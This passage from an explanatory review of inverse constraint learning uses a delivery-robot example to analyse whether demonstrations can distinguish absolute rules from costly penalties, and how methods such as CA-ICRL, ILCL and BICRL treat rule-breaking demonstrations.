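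Subramanian and colleagues use this to decide when the learner needs more demonstrations. The user also sets a target for the reward. If there are too few demonstrations, the constraint is so strict that the best policy under it falls short of the target. The user then collects more demonstrations and trains again until the policy reaches it. In a test with the Walker robot at 80% confidence, the method needed more demonstrations as they raised the target from 1,000 to 2,000. A shortfall can also mean that the true rule makes the target impossible, in which case no number of demonstrations will be enough.

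Experiments on CA-ICRL used five simulated robots with random noise in their movements and two motorway tasks, one with a minimum distance between cars and one with a speed limit. At 70% confidence, fewer than 30% of trajectories broke the rule on every robot except the pendulum, which is difficult for all the methods tested. CA-ICRL generally earned more reward and broke fewer rules than four competing methods, including VICRL, and most of the differences were statistically significant. With 150 demonstrations for the Walker, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward, and levels of 70% to 80% gave the best balance.

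Subramanian and colleagues treat a violation rate below 30% as consistent with a confidence of 70%, but confidence is about whether the learned rule is at least as strict as the true one, not how many trajectories contain violations. A method that learned a slightly too loose rule in every training run would fail the 70% requirement, yet it might lead to violations in only 5% of trajectories. A more direct test would compare the learned rule with the true one in each of the 50 training runs and count how often it was at least as strict.

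The CA-ICRL paper includes one check of the probabilities themselves. For each robot, it compares the network's probabilities with how often the network was right on 250 simulated trajectories that kept the rule and 250 that broke it. CA-ICRL's probabilities were closer than VICRL's on four robots and about equally close on the pendulum. This is good evidence that CA-ICRL is better calibrated than VICRL, at least for rules as simple as a limit on position.

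The method requires a lot of computation. It compares every new trajectory with every demonstration, and the robot experiments took about 80 hours on average on a machine with two high-end graphics processors. It also assumes the demonstrators never make mistakes, and Subramanian and colleagues say it can't guarantee that the policy will never violate a constraint.

### How likely a rule is and how much it matters

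A learner that is certain of a mild penalty can make the same decision as one that thinks a severe penalty is possible but unlikely. Suppose one learner is certain that entering the staff room carries a penalty of 2, while another gives an 80% chance that there is no rule and a 20% chance that the penalty is 10. Both expect to lose 2 by entering the room. This equals what they gain by taking the short route through it, so the short route and the detour are equally good, at −6.

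The difference appears if the robot can ask the staff. The first learner gains nothing from asking, because it already knows the penalty. The second would learn 80% of the time that the short route carries no penalty, and would take it for a reward of −4. Otherwise it would take the detour for −6. Asking therefore raises its average reward per run by 1.6, from −6 to −4.4. A learner that stored only the expected penalty could not tell that asking was worthwhile.

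Many of the numbers between 0 and 1 in this field mix these quantities or measure something else. Glazier and colleagues' zeta depends on how far a penalty stands out from other variation in the reward. In CA-ICRL, φ can be low because most people would judge a trajectory unsafe or because the learner has seen too few similar demonstrations. It doesn't measure how much harm would follow in either case. Careful drivers avoid both scratching the paint and hitting a pedestrian, so a learner could give both a φ near zero and the same cost.

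PBICRL makes the clearest distinction between whether a rule exists and how much it matters, using an indicator for the first and a weight for the second, but it relies on a person's rankings to learn the weight. Ordinary demonstrations provide much more evidence about a rule's existence than about its severity. For example, ten detours make it almost certain that a rule exists, but they barely help distinguish a penalty of 10 from a ban.

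## Whether behaviour can tell an absolute rule from a very costly one

Suppose the staff have now driven the delivery robot to the lift 100 times and taken the detour every time. The learner can be almost certain that a rule applies to the staff-only room. Scobee and Sastry's method would record a ban and Glazier and colleagues' method a penalty, and the robot would behave differently under each when carrying something urgent. Whether the 100 runs are evidence for either answer depends on how much the staff stood to gain by breaking the rule.

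### A hundred detours

Under a ban, the staff take the detour every time, so the 100 runs have a probability of almost exactly 1. Under a penalty of 10, with beta still at 1, they use the room in about one run in 3,000, so the probability of seeing no violation in 100 runs is 0.97. The runs are only 1.03 times as probable under the ban as under the penalty, which is far too small a difference to support a conclusion. The staff would have to take about 9,000 detours in a row to make the runs 20 times as probable under the ban.

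Now suppose the robot carries medicine, and a bonus for early arrival raises the reward of the short route from −4 to 6. The gain from violation is then 12. A penalty of 10 leaves the short route at −4, which is still better than the detour, so staff who faced this penalty would go through the room in 88% of runs, while staff who faced a ban never would. Under the penalty, the probability of a detour is 12% on a single run and less than one in a billion on ten runs in a row. Ten medicine runs that all take the detour therefore show that the penalty isn't 10, which thousands of parcel runs could not show.

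They don't show that the room is off limits, because a penalty of 30 would also explain them. With g as the gain and w as the penalty, N detours in a row have the probability

P(N detours) = (1 + exp(g − w))^(−N)

This value rises towards 1 as w grows, and a ban gives exactly 1. So however many detours the staff take, and however large the gain, some finite penalty explains the detours almost as well as a ban does.

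### A minimum price

Demonstrators who never break a rule can therefore show only that the penalty for breaking it is at least a certain size. The table lists the smallest penalty at which their runs have a probability of at least 5%.

| Detours in a row | Minimum penalty, gain of 2 | Minimum penalty, gain of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 17.8 |

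Raising the gain by 1 raises the minimum by 1, while making ten times as many runs raises it by only about 2.3. One detour with medicine on board sets a higher minimum than 1,000 detours with ordinary parcels, and it would take about 3,500 of those to match it. If the staff always chose perfectly, one detour would show that the price is at least as large as the gain, and repeating it would add no information.

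A learner could use prior probabilities to decide between a ban and a penalty. Suppose it starts with even odds and thinks that a penalty would be equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Ten detours with a gain of 12 raise the probability of a ban to only 54%, because most of the penalties it considered would also have kept the staff out. Ten detours with a gain of 90 raise it to 93%. But if the learner had allowed for penalties up to 1,000, the ten detours with a gain of 90 would raise it to only 52%. The conclusion therefore depends on the largest penalty included in the prior, which the staff's behaviour doesn't establish.

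An upper limit on the penalty for breaking the rule has to come from other evidence, such as a person's ranking of good and bad runs, or a demonstrator who deliberately breaks the rule when the gain is large enough. Ordinary demonstrations seldom include such deliberate violations. Most drivers never face a situation in which they would gain a lot by hitting a pedestrian, and no researcher could ethically create one.

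This makes it less surprising that Hugessen and colleagues could match or beat earlier constraint-learning methods by learning a correction to the reward. Their demonstrators obeyed yes-or-no limits, and a large enough penalty explains that behaviour as well.

### When the learner has the reward wrong

The estimate of the minimum penalty is only as accurate as the learner's estimate of the gain from breaking the rule. Under the maximum-entropy model, behaviour depends on the difference between the penalty and the gain. If the learner overestimates the gain by 3, it also overestimates the penalty by 3, and its predictions for that task are still exactly right, so more demonstrations of the task can't reveal the error.

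For example, if the medicine bonus matters to the hospital but not to the staff, the staff's gain may still be 2. A hundred detours would then support a minimum penalty of 5.5, but a learner that assumed a gain of 12 would calculate 15.5.

The error can also lead a learner to infer a rule that doesn't exist. Suppose the detour passes a coffee machine, and the staff value the stop at 4 units of reward. The detour is now worth +2 to them, so they would choose it in 88% of runs without any rule, and ten detours in a row would have a probability of 28%. A learner unaware of the coffee would calculate that these ten runs had a probability of less than one in a billion without a rule, and would infer that a rule existed.

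*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* describes the same problem for safety filters, which correct a controller's commands when they would lead somewhere unsafe. A reference controller takes the place of the known reward. If the demonstrator departs from this controller for reasons unrelated to safety, the learner treats the states that only the controller would have visited as forbidden. The paper calls the result a conservative estimate of the true constraint. That is accurate for the area the rule covers, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the penalty, because overestimating the gain from breaking a rule makes a mild rule look severe.

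### Every cost that fits

A learner can describe all the rules that are consistent with the expert's behaviour instead of choosing one. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define this set for constrained Markov decision processes. A cost function is feasible if it makes the expert's policy the best one within the budget. They keep only the feasible cost functions that make as few actions as possible costlier than the expert's own.

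They then show what conditions membership in the set places on each action. Here, an action's "long-run cost" is the expected cost of taking it once and then following the expert.

| Action | Example | Long-run cost compared with the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| The expert takes it | Detour | Equal |
| The expert never takes it, and it would earn more reward | Staff room | Higher |
| The expert never takes it, and it would not earn more | Basement | No higher |

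An action the expert avoided is evidence of a rule only if it would have earned more than the expert's choice. In an informal explanation, Yue and colleagues also say that a different route with the same reward as the expert's must break a rule, but under their formal result such routes belong in the last row. The formal result makes more sense, because someone who always picks the left of two equally good corridors may just have a habit.

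When the budget is zero, the costs in the set have the form

cost of an action = k × (its reward advantage over the expert's choice)

where k can be any positive number for an action that would earn more, and can differ from one action to the next. For actions that would earn less, k has to be zero, because costs can't be negative. The room's advantage is 2, so its cost could be 0.02 or 2,000. With a budget of zero, either value forbids it completely. The demonstrations therefore determine which actions have a cost but leave the size of that cost open.

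The demonstrations don't determine whether the rule is absolute either, because the budget is one of the learner's inputs. Suppose the learner receives a budget of 0.05 instead of zero. Yue and colleagues prove that if an expert passes up an action that would earn more, the expert must already be spending the whole budget, since otherwise they could use what was left to take that action occasionally. Ignoring discounting, staff who always take the detour must then be spending 0.05 on the detour itself, and the room must cost more than that. The same runs are consistent with a ban on the room and with a soft limit under which the detour is slightly costly, so the kind of rule the learner infers depends on the budget it is given.

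Yue and colleagues' analysis also gives a reason to prefer demonstrations with large differences in reward. Halving the smallest non-zero difference between an action's reward and the expert's roughly quadruples their worst-case estimate of the samples needed. When the difference is tiny, a small mistake about how the environment works can change whether an action seems better than the expert's.

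They tested their exploration strategies on four grids in which 5% of moves were random. The learned policies approached the expert's reward and cost on all four, but on two of them the learned constraints never fully overlapped with the true ones. Entering the constrained places that the learner missed would not have brought the expert more reward, and the same was true of the diagonal moves that Scobee and Sastry's learner missed.

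### Many tasks in one maze

Watching people do several tasks under the same rule can provide more varied gains. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend who helps in the kitchen. Whether you ask them to make toast or clean the dishes, you expect them not to break your plates, without having to say so. The paper's method assumes that the learner knows the reward for each task and that one constraint applies to all of them.

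Training alternates between finding policies and revising the constraint, much as in Gaurav and colleagues' method, but the constraint must fit every task at once. With only one task, the learner tends to forbid every place the demonstrator didn't visit, as in Scobee and Sastry's unrestricted search. With several tasks, a corridor that was useless for one delivery stays permitted if a demonstrator used it for another.

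Kim and colleagues first gave a simulated four-legged robot single tasks with a hidden limit on its speed or position. The learner searched only among linear rules and recovered the true limit in both cases. When they added random noise to the demonstrators' actions, the learner no longer recovered the limit exactly, but its policy earned more reward than the demonstrators and was just as safe.

The harder test used a maze with ten tasks. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. A network trained on a single task predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks, or taking the highest, also failed to recover the real walls. One network trained on all ten tasks together recovered them approximately.

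This is good evidence that variety helps a learner find where a rule applies. Since the walls were passable, the maze could also have shown whether a robot would cross one for enough reward. But Kim and colleagues trained their demonstrators to stay within a cost limit, using a weight on violations that adjusts until the limit holds, so there was no fixed trade-off between reward and violations for the learner to find. The learner also sets a new weight for each task, so it never has to determine how much reward would justify crossing a wall.

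Their theory has the same gap. They prove that the learner can recover the constraint exactly, apart from its scale, if it sees as many different optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, which would be 648 on a 9-by-9 grid with eight directions of movement. No demonstrator's pattern of visits may be a mixture of the others', and each demonstrator has to use every reachable state and action at least occasionally. The result covers limits on an average, in a version where costs can be negative and a safe step can offset an unsafe one. It doesn't apply to bans, because someone who obeys a ban never enters the forbidden state. Even for limits on an average, the learner can't tell a cost of 1 from a cost of 1,000, because the scale is unknown.

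Kim and colleagues accept that these conditions are very strong, and argue that exact recovery is the wrong goal for realistic problems. They prove instead that, with enough randomly chosen tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that are on average nearly as safe and rewarding as the demonstrators' on new tasks of the same kind. This guarantee is more useful for a robot in a familiar kitchen, but it holds only on average, so it gives little assurance about a single task where breaking a plate would bring an unusually large reward.

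### Splitting behaviour into a task and a rule

Kim and colleagues' method still requires each task's reward to be known. The method in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, by Jang, Song and Park, needs only the reward's general form, such as "closer to the goal is better". It splits the overall reward in two, making the task part as large as possible and treating the remainder as the constraint. For a new task, a designer supplies a new task reward and keeps the learned remainder.

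Adding 3 to both the task's gain and the penalty leaves the overall reward unchanged, so the demonstrations can't determine the split between them. The split therefore depends on the general form the designer chose for the task reward and on the preference for a task reward that explains as much as possible. A different choice could give a different penalty for the same behaviour.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robot tasks, with 32 demonstrations each: carrying an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees, following a wall at a set distance, and wiping a curved surface with at least a minimum force. For the tray task, they trained the learner with a bar-shaped object and tested it in 6,000 environments with three types of object. Half of the environments had starts and goals similar to those in the demonstrations, and the other half had random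 ones. The method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials and led the next best method, that of Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72%. It had the lowest violation rate on all three tasks.

Another test checked directly whether the method separates the rule from the task, using 100 demonstrations and 100 random environments in a simpler reaching task. The inferred constraint had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while those inferred by competing methods correlated strongly with it. A real robot arm that learned from 16 demonstrations with the bar then carried a T-shaped object without tilting it much. These results support the claim that the method separates the rule from the task well enough to reuse the rule, though the robot arm test was only qualitative.

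Jang and colleagues don't address whether the rule was absolute. They set the limit on the learned cost equal to the highest cost in the demonstrations, so no demonstrated step can break the rule. A demonstrator who accepted a penalty to tilt the tray would have raised the limit. In the new task, training also picks a new weight for the constraint, as in Kim and colleagues' method, and this discards whatever weight the original split implied. They say they aim to keep the cost within the limit at every step, but they optimise an expected value, so steps below the limit can offset an occasional step above it.

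### Different aims under the same rule

People who do the same task with different aims gain different amounts from breaking a rule. If staff in a hurry and staff with time to spare all avoid the room, the learner can use the hurried staff's behaviour to set the minimum penalty for entering it. Shah and colleagues use this kind of mixed data, but to separate shared rules from individual tastes. Their method sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups, estimates a reward for each group, and bans a place only if the ban makes the whole set of demonstrations more probable.

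On a very small problem, a 5-by-5 grid, the average squared error in the constraints was 0.027, much lower than the 0.25 for a later version of Scobee and Sastry's method and the 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. If every tile is either allowed or forbidden, an error of 0.25 means about six wrong tiles out of 25, and 0.027 means less than one.

Allowing for different aims doesn't seem to explain the method's advantage over the older methods. Shah and colleagues compared their method with a version that assumed everyone had the same aim, repeating the test with 50 random samples of demonstrations. The errors were 0.023 and 0.027, a gap much smaller than the variation between samples, and both versions wrongly banned about 2% of the allowed tiles. The advantage probably comes mostly from estimating the reward during training, which both versions do and the older methods don't.

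The experiment could not have shown whether the rule was absolute. The forbidden tiles were water, and the simulated environment made it impossible for the demonstrators to step on them, whatever the reward. Both groups' true rewards also penalised water, and the learner inferred a negative weight for it in each group as well as banning the tiles. Demonstrators would avoid water whether they strongly disliked it or could not step on it, so their behaviour could not separate the two explanations.

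Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold for accepting a ban is too low, the method may treat a tile that people merely dislike as forbidden. They call tuning this threshold arguably the most critical step. When tuning, they average the log-likelihood over the demonstrations, which their written stopping rule does not do. On a 5-by-5 grid, the highest of the four thresholds they tried, 2.0, gave the fewest false bans. But whatever the threshold, the method accepts a ban based on how much it improves the fit, and a strong dislike improves the fit nearly as much. Shah and colleagues list the restriction to hard constraints as a limitation, and say their method doesn't cover cases such as speed limits that drivers occasionally break.

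A direct test would have the learner distinguish demonstrators who obey a ban from demonstrators who face a large but finite penalty, in situations where the gain from a violation is sometimes smaller and sometimes larger than that penalty. Kim and colleagues, Jang and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues each gave all the demonstrators in an experiment the same kind of rule. Glazier and colleagues used a uniform penalty of 50 in their random grids. Papadimitriou and Brown assume that every violation has a finite penalty, and they used penalties of 10 and 100.

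### Why assume a ban anyway

If the demonstrations can't decide, the learner's designer has to, and there are good reasons to choose a ban. Scobee and Sastry argue that a simple reward with a set of hard constraints often describes behaviour more succinctly than a reward that has to explain everything. Shah and colleagues add that a reward fitted closely to behaviour can become overly complex and brittle to small changes. A penalty of 5.5 for the staff room would be only the smallest value that 100 parcel runs allow, though it could be mistaken for a measurement.

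Safety is a stronger reason to treat the rule as absolute. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) points out that a robot can guarantee safe behaviour by enforcing a hard constraint, but not by using a softened penalty. Mistaking a penalty for a ban is also a much less serious mistake than the reverse. Suppose the penalty for entering the room is at least 5.5 and a new delivery has a gain of 8. If the robot treats the rule as a ban and the true penalty is 5.5, it misses a net gain of 2.5. If it treats the penalty as 5.5 and the rule is really a ban, it does something that no reward could justify.

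People also tend to state rules without saying how much benefit would justify breaking them. Someone who asks a friend for toast doesn't usually say how much faster it would have to arrive to justify a broken plate. Chou and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has to avoid the scene of an accident whatever its destination. Someone giving that instruction would be unlikely to mention how much time a passenger could save by driving through the scene.

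But people who state a rule absolutely don't always mean it that way. The same friend would probably break every plate in the kitchen to put out a fire. Glazier and colleagues prefer penalties for this reason. A penalty can be made large enough to approximate a ban as closely as anyone likes, but a ban can't approximate a small penalty. A ban also doesn't help when every available option breaks some rule. If the detour is flooded and the basement is locked, a robot banned from the staff room can only stop, even if the staff would have walked through without hesitating.

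The loss calculation also assumes that some rule exists. If the staff took the detour to get coffee, a ban loses the whole gain of 8 on every such delivery and protects nobody. The case for a ban is therefore strongest when the learner has independent evidence of a rule, such as a sign on the door, and weakest when the only evidence is that the staff's behaviour differs from what a guessed reward predicts.

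A designer could have the robot store both the smallest penalty that fits the runs and the gains that the staff passed up, instead of choosing between a ban and a single penalty. After 100 detours that each passed up a gain of 12, the robot could stay out of the room for any gain well below 15.5, because a ban and every penalty that fits the runs lead to the same choice there. For a gain of 40, the choice depends on which of them is right, so the robot could ask.

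## How the methods treat demonstrators who break the rule

Suppose the staff drive the delivery robot to the lift 100 times with ordinary parcels. They take the detour 99 times and go through the staff-only room once. The learner's conclusion should depend on why they went through the room that time.

The driver may have slipped, for example by pressing the wrong button. The driver may have chosen a permitted route and had bad luck, such as a crowd pushing the robot through the door. The driver may have broken the rule on purpose because the parcel was worth it. Or the rule may have an exception that the learner doesn't represent, such as permission to use the room when it is empty. All four explanations would produce the same recording, but they predict different behaviour on other deliveries.

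| Explanation | What the violation rate depends on | Effect of raising the gain from 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | How careful the driver is | None |
| Bad luck | How risky the chosen route is | None, unless staff start choosing riskier routes |
| Deliberate trade | The gain compared with the penalty | Many more violations |
| Exception | How often the exempting condition holds | Little, unless urgent deliveries meet the condition more often |

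### One violation in 100 trips

Under a strict ban, a single run through the room gives the whole set of runs a probability of zero, so the learner has to reject the ban. If its only other hypothesis is that there is no rule, it becomes certain of that, even though without a rule the chance that only one of 100 runs would go through the room is less than one in 10^89.

With beta at 1, a penalty of 6.6 can explain the violation, because staff would then be expected to use the room in 1% of runs. The observed sequence of runs has a probability of 0.0037 under this penalty. A ban with a 1% slip rate fits equally well, because it gives each run the same probability. More deliveries with a gain of 2 therefore can't show which explanation is right.

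Urgent deliveries, which have a gain of 8, can distinguish the penalty model from the slip model. The penalty model predicts violations in 80% of these runs, and the slip model predicts them in 1%. A detour on an urgent delivery is therefore about five times as probable under the slip model, and three in a row are about 125 times as probable.

This assumes that the penalty is exactly 6.6, which one violation can't establish. By a standard 95% confidence interval, the true violation rate could be from 0.03% to 5.4%, so the penalty could be from 4.9 to 10.3. At a gain of 8, staff would use the room in 96% of runs under the lowest penalty and 9% under the highest. Staff would have to take the detour on about 35 urgent runs in a row to make the highest penalty 20 times less probable than the slip model.

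Even with the 6.6 penalty, going through the room would have a total reward of −10.6, against −6 for the detour. The maximum-entropy model therefore treats the violation as a poor choice too, but one that becomes more likely as the gain rises. The violation would be worthwhile only if the gain on that run exceeded the penalty, perhaps because the parcel contained medicine.

A single violation is strong evidence that the rule is tradeable if the learner can see that the gain was higher on that run. Suppose the one run through the room had a gain of 12. That run has a probability of 1% if the rule is absolute and demonstrators slip 1% of the time, but 95% if breaking the rule carries a penalty of 9. The violation also puts an upper limit on the penalty, which demonstrations without violations don't provide.

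A separate 1% budget for each kind of delivery makes the same predictions as the slip model at both gains, but it treats violations as permitted rather than as errors. A robot that learned the budget would deliberately drive through the room once in 100 runs, while a robot that learned a ban with slips would try never to do so. The violation rate can't distinguish the two models, but a driver's behavior during a violation might. A driver who had slipped might stop and reverse out of the room, while one using an allowance would keep going.

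### Methods that need clean demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry warn that their method may learn a less restrictive set of constraints if a demonstration breaks a rule, because it discards any candidate constraint that a demonstration violates. Suppose the staff room has a blue floor, and the learner could ban either blue tiles in general or individual tiles. If one demonstration crosses two blue tiles, the learner discards the general ban and the bans on those two tiles, but it can still ban the other blue tiles one by one. It may end up banning the whole room except the path the demonstrator took by mistake.

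Scobee and Sastry would like to relax the need for clean demonstrations because people often collect runs without recording which ones succeeded. Their adjustment for uncertain outcomes assumes that somebody has removed the failed runs. Removing them distorts what the remaining runs show about the demonstrators' choices. If staff choose a crowded corridor in half their runs, and the crowd pushes the robot into the room in a fifth of those, the corridor accounts for only 44% of the runs that remain. The adjustment corrects for this by scaling down the expected frequency of each action according to its chance of failure.

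Recent methods, including the 2026 one by Zhang and colleagues, still need clean demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ICSDICE, which learns from the expert's demonstrations and from a separate set of recordings that may contain violations. According to Liu and colleagues, ICSDICE looks for behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's and assigns a cost to at least one step in it that the expert never took. A run through the staff room therefore helps the learner find the rule if it is in the separate recordings, but makes the learner treat the room as allowed if it is among the expert's demonstrations.

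### Violations as evidence of a limit or a price

Other methods accept violations without contradiction. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the objective of Kim and colleagues, which compares the learner's cost with the expert's cost instead of with zero. Under every candidate constraint, the learner's policy may cost no more than the expert's. If the staff go through the room once in 100 runs, the robot may do so too. This is the right result if the staff had a budget, but if the violation was a mistake, as when the driver slipped, the method still permits the learner to repeat it. That is a particular problem for this paper, which aims to build safety filters.

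*Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar) lists the ability to learn from suboptimal demonstrations as an advantage of its method, BICRL. But suboptimal demonstrations don't necessarily break a rule. For example, a driver who takes the robot through the basement makes a poor choice but never enters the staff room.

BICRL can also accept violations, but only if its penalty is finite. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the weight λ multiplies the logarithm of an indicator that is 0 for a forbidden state. Taken literally, this makes the penalty infinite for any positive λ, so one violation would rule out the constraint. But they also say that the learner estimates λ along with the constraints, which makes sense only if the penalty is finite.

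With a finite penalty, a learner like BICRL would keep the staff-room rule after one violation and estimate a penalty of about 6.6. It would then predict violations in 80% of deliveries with a gain of 8, even if that one violation was a slip. With one penalty for every rule, a mistake in one room would also lower the estimate for another. For example, if the staff drove past a second forbidden room 100 times, also with a gain of 2, and never entered it, the shared penalty would be about 7.3 for both rooms.

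The ranked demonstrations of Papadimitriou and Brown avoid this, but they require a person to recognise the violation. If that person labels the run through the room as bad, the learner no longer has to treat it as something the staff chose, or predict violations in 80% of urgent deliveries.

A learner could also allow for slips explicitly by giving them a fixed rate. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, a ban with a 1% slip rate and no rule. One run through the room then divides the odds of a ban by 88, and each detour multiplies them by 8.3, so slightly more than two detours cancel out one violation. If the learner instead assumed a strict ban with no slips, one violation would rule out the ban, however many detours it saw.

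The slip rate would have to come from other data, such as how often the same drivers bump into walls, which nobody does on purpose. If the learner could set the rate to any value, it could dismiss real evidence that staff were free to use the room.

### A limit on risk

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, adapt Scobee and Sastry's method to environments where actions have uncertain outcomes. They judge demonstrators by the risk of the action they chose, not by where it happened to lead. Each forbidden state x has a risk limit, written ψ(x):

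P(the next state is x | present state and action) ≤ ψ(x)

A limit of 0 strictly bans any action that could lead to x, and a limit of 1 means there is no rule. The method still treats each action as either allowed or forbidden, because chance affects where a demonstrator ends up but not which action they choose.

For each candidate state, the learner sets the limit at the highest probability of entering that state that any demonstrator accepted at any step. A lower limit would rule out one of the demonstrations, and a higher one would explain them less well. The learner raises the limit if it would otherwise leave some neighbouring state with no permitted action. It then adds the candidate that makes the demonstrations most probable, and repeats.

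Suppose the staff steer the robot past the door of the staff room, where a crowd has a 2% chance of pushing it inside. If the one violation happened this way, the learner sets the room's limit at 2%, which still rules out deliberately driving in. But if the driver steered into the room by mistake, the chosen action had about a 100% chance of entering it, so the limit becomes 100% and the rule disappears. The method can therefore handle violations caused by chance, but a single driving mistake is as damaging as it is for Scobee and Sastry's learner.

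The limit is also only the largest risk that demonstrators took, and they might have accepted more. It applies to each step separately, whereas a budget would limit the total risk over the run. A robot that faced a 2% risk at each of ten steps would have an 18% chance of entering the room during the run.

McPherson and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. Each move had a 10% chance of going in one of the seven other directions. This slippage, as they call it, came from the environment rather than errors by the demonstrator. The first three constraints the learner added greatly increased the probability of the demonstrations, and the fifth was also correct. The sixth, on the edge of the area the demonstrators had covered, was wrong, and real constraints outside that area remained undiscovered.

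The test is good evidence that the method can find forbidden places when moves are unreliable. The paper also lists learning how much risk people accept as a contribution, but the test doesn't show this, because the researchers fixed the limit at 0.25 for every state instead of having the learner estimate it.

The demonstrations couldn't have revealed this limit anyway. A move aimed at a forbidden cell entered it 90% of the time, and a move aimed at another neighbouring cell entered the forbidden one about 1.4% of the time, so any limit between those two figures would have allowed the same moves. McPherson and colleagues also ask whether a model that accounts for how people misjudge risk would describe human experts better.

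### Tests with rule-breaking demonstrations

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* directly tests how violations affect learning. The benchmark trains simulated experts on the true rule and can leave out runs that break it. For this test, the researchers made the experts take random actions during recording, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained violations. The main results are for the HalfCheetah robot, which had to stay in front of a hidden line.

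The researchers compared four methods: GACL, BC2L, MECL (based on Anwar and colleagues' method) and VICRL. GACL and BC2L both train a classifier to separate the expert's behaviour from the learner's, but GACL adds the result to the reward and BC2L uses it as a constraint. The more violations the demonstrations contained, the more often the learned policies broke the rule and the less reward they earned before doing so. GACL and BC2L were affected most. MECL was the most robust, although its performance dropped sharply when the violation rate reached 80%. VICRL was less robust than MECL, even though it infers a distribution over constraints. The paper leaves the problem of designing a method that can cope with violations to future work.

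MECL was the method least affected by violations, but it wasn't the safest when the demonstrations were clean. On the same robot, its policies then broke the rule in 40% of test runs, compared with 47% for BC2L and 0% for GACL and VICRL. In Hugessen and colleagues' later test, however, MECL's violations stayed near zero at all three proportions. The difference suggests that a method's implementation and training can matter as much as the quality of the demonstrations.

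The violations came from random actions, so the test covers slips but doesn't show how the methods would treat demonstrators who broke the rule when they had more to gain. The percentages count trajectories with at least one violating step, so they don't measure how much of each trajectory broke the rule.

It is also unclear what a good learner should conclude when 80% of demonstrations break the rule. In the delivery example, staff with no rule would use the room in 88% of runs, so staff who used it in 80% would seem to face a penalty of only 0.6. A learner with no other information would have little reason to infer a serious rule, but the benchmark scores it against the rule the experts originally learned.

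A separate test added random noise to the robots' movements, which is closer to bad luck than to deliberate rule-breaking. The methods generally coped until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.1. Moderate noise led MECL and BC2L to learn stricter constraints, so their policies broke the true rule less often. This is useful for safety, but it doesn't show that they estimated the rule more accurately.

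### When the rule has an exception

Suppose staff may take the robot through the room only after it has stopped at reception to have its wheels cleaned. If one delivery in 88 includes this stop, and the stop doesn't change the rewards, staff will use the room in about 1% of runs. A learner that tracks only the robot's position would misclassify these runs as occasional violations of a rule against entering the room.

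It could explain those runs with a penalty of 6.6, a 1% slip rate or a 1% budget. If the building then started sending every delivery through reception, staff would use the room in 88% of runs without breaking any rule, but all three explanations would still predict 1%.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) presents a method that learns rules about the order of events and expresses them in a form of temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In one task, an agent must always avoid red regions and must avoid blue regions until it has reached a green one. A demonstrator who crosses blue after reaching green follows the rule, but a learner that judges each location separately must treat blue as either always forbidden or always allowed.

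ILCL alternates between searching for a formula and training a policy. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and changes earlier formulas and keeps the ones that score best. A formula scores well if many of the runs from earlier learned policies break it, and it loses points for being long. The new policy is then trained to earn as much reward as possible while satisfying the formula. During this training, the agent's state includes its progress through the formula, so the policy can behave differently once the agent has reached green.

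Cho et al. compared ILCL with three state-based constraint learners, from Anwar et al., Jang et al. and Kim et al., and with Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, which learn rewards for behaviour with several stages. The learners received 20 demonstrations for each of two navigation tasks, the one with red, blue and green regions and another that required visiting coloured regions in a set order. They received 100 for each of the other two tasks, wiping a surface and inserting a peg into a shallow hole.

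ILCL had the lowest violation rate in all four training environments. In new environments, with larger spaces, wavier surfaces or more steeply tilted holes, every competing method broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except Hier-AIRL when wiping, which broke it less often but frequently got stuck at the starting point.

These results show that methods without a memory of earlier events do badly on rules that depend on those events, but not that state-based methods are worse in general. Cho and colleagues gave every method the features that the true rules used, such as the distance to the nearest blue region. But a state-based method would also need a feature recording whether the agent had already reached green. Scobee and Sastry suggest that their algorithm could be extended in this direction, because it already tracks which features a trajectory has met.

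ILCL also broke the true rule in 63.3% of runs when it inserted pegs into the more steeply tilted holes. Cho and colleagues explain that one step outside the rule makes a whole run count as a violation, and that most of the violations were small. They add that training enforces the formula through a finite weight on violations, so the policy may give up some compliance for more reward in a new setting.

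One test of the learned formulas used 1,000 runs per task that satisfied them exactly. On average, 7.8% of these runs broke the true rule, ranging from none for wiping to 18.5% for visiting the regions in order. In the task with red, blue and green regions, 1.3% did. There, the learner estimated the distance to keep from red as 0.205 (true value 0.2) and the distance from blue as 0.267 (true value 0.25). This is good evidence that ILCL can find both the structure of a conditional rule and its approximate limits.

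An exception can also depend on who is driving. If a few staff have a pass for the room, their runs through it look like violations of a rule that doesn't apply to them. MM-ICRL, a 2023 method described by Liu and colleagues, sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups by similarity and learns a separate constraint for each group. In the delivery example, it would need enough runs from the pass holders to recognise them as a group. With only one run through the room, it couldn't tell whether the driver had a pass or had made a mistake.

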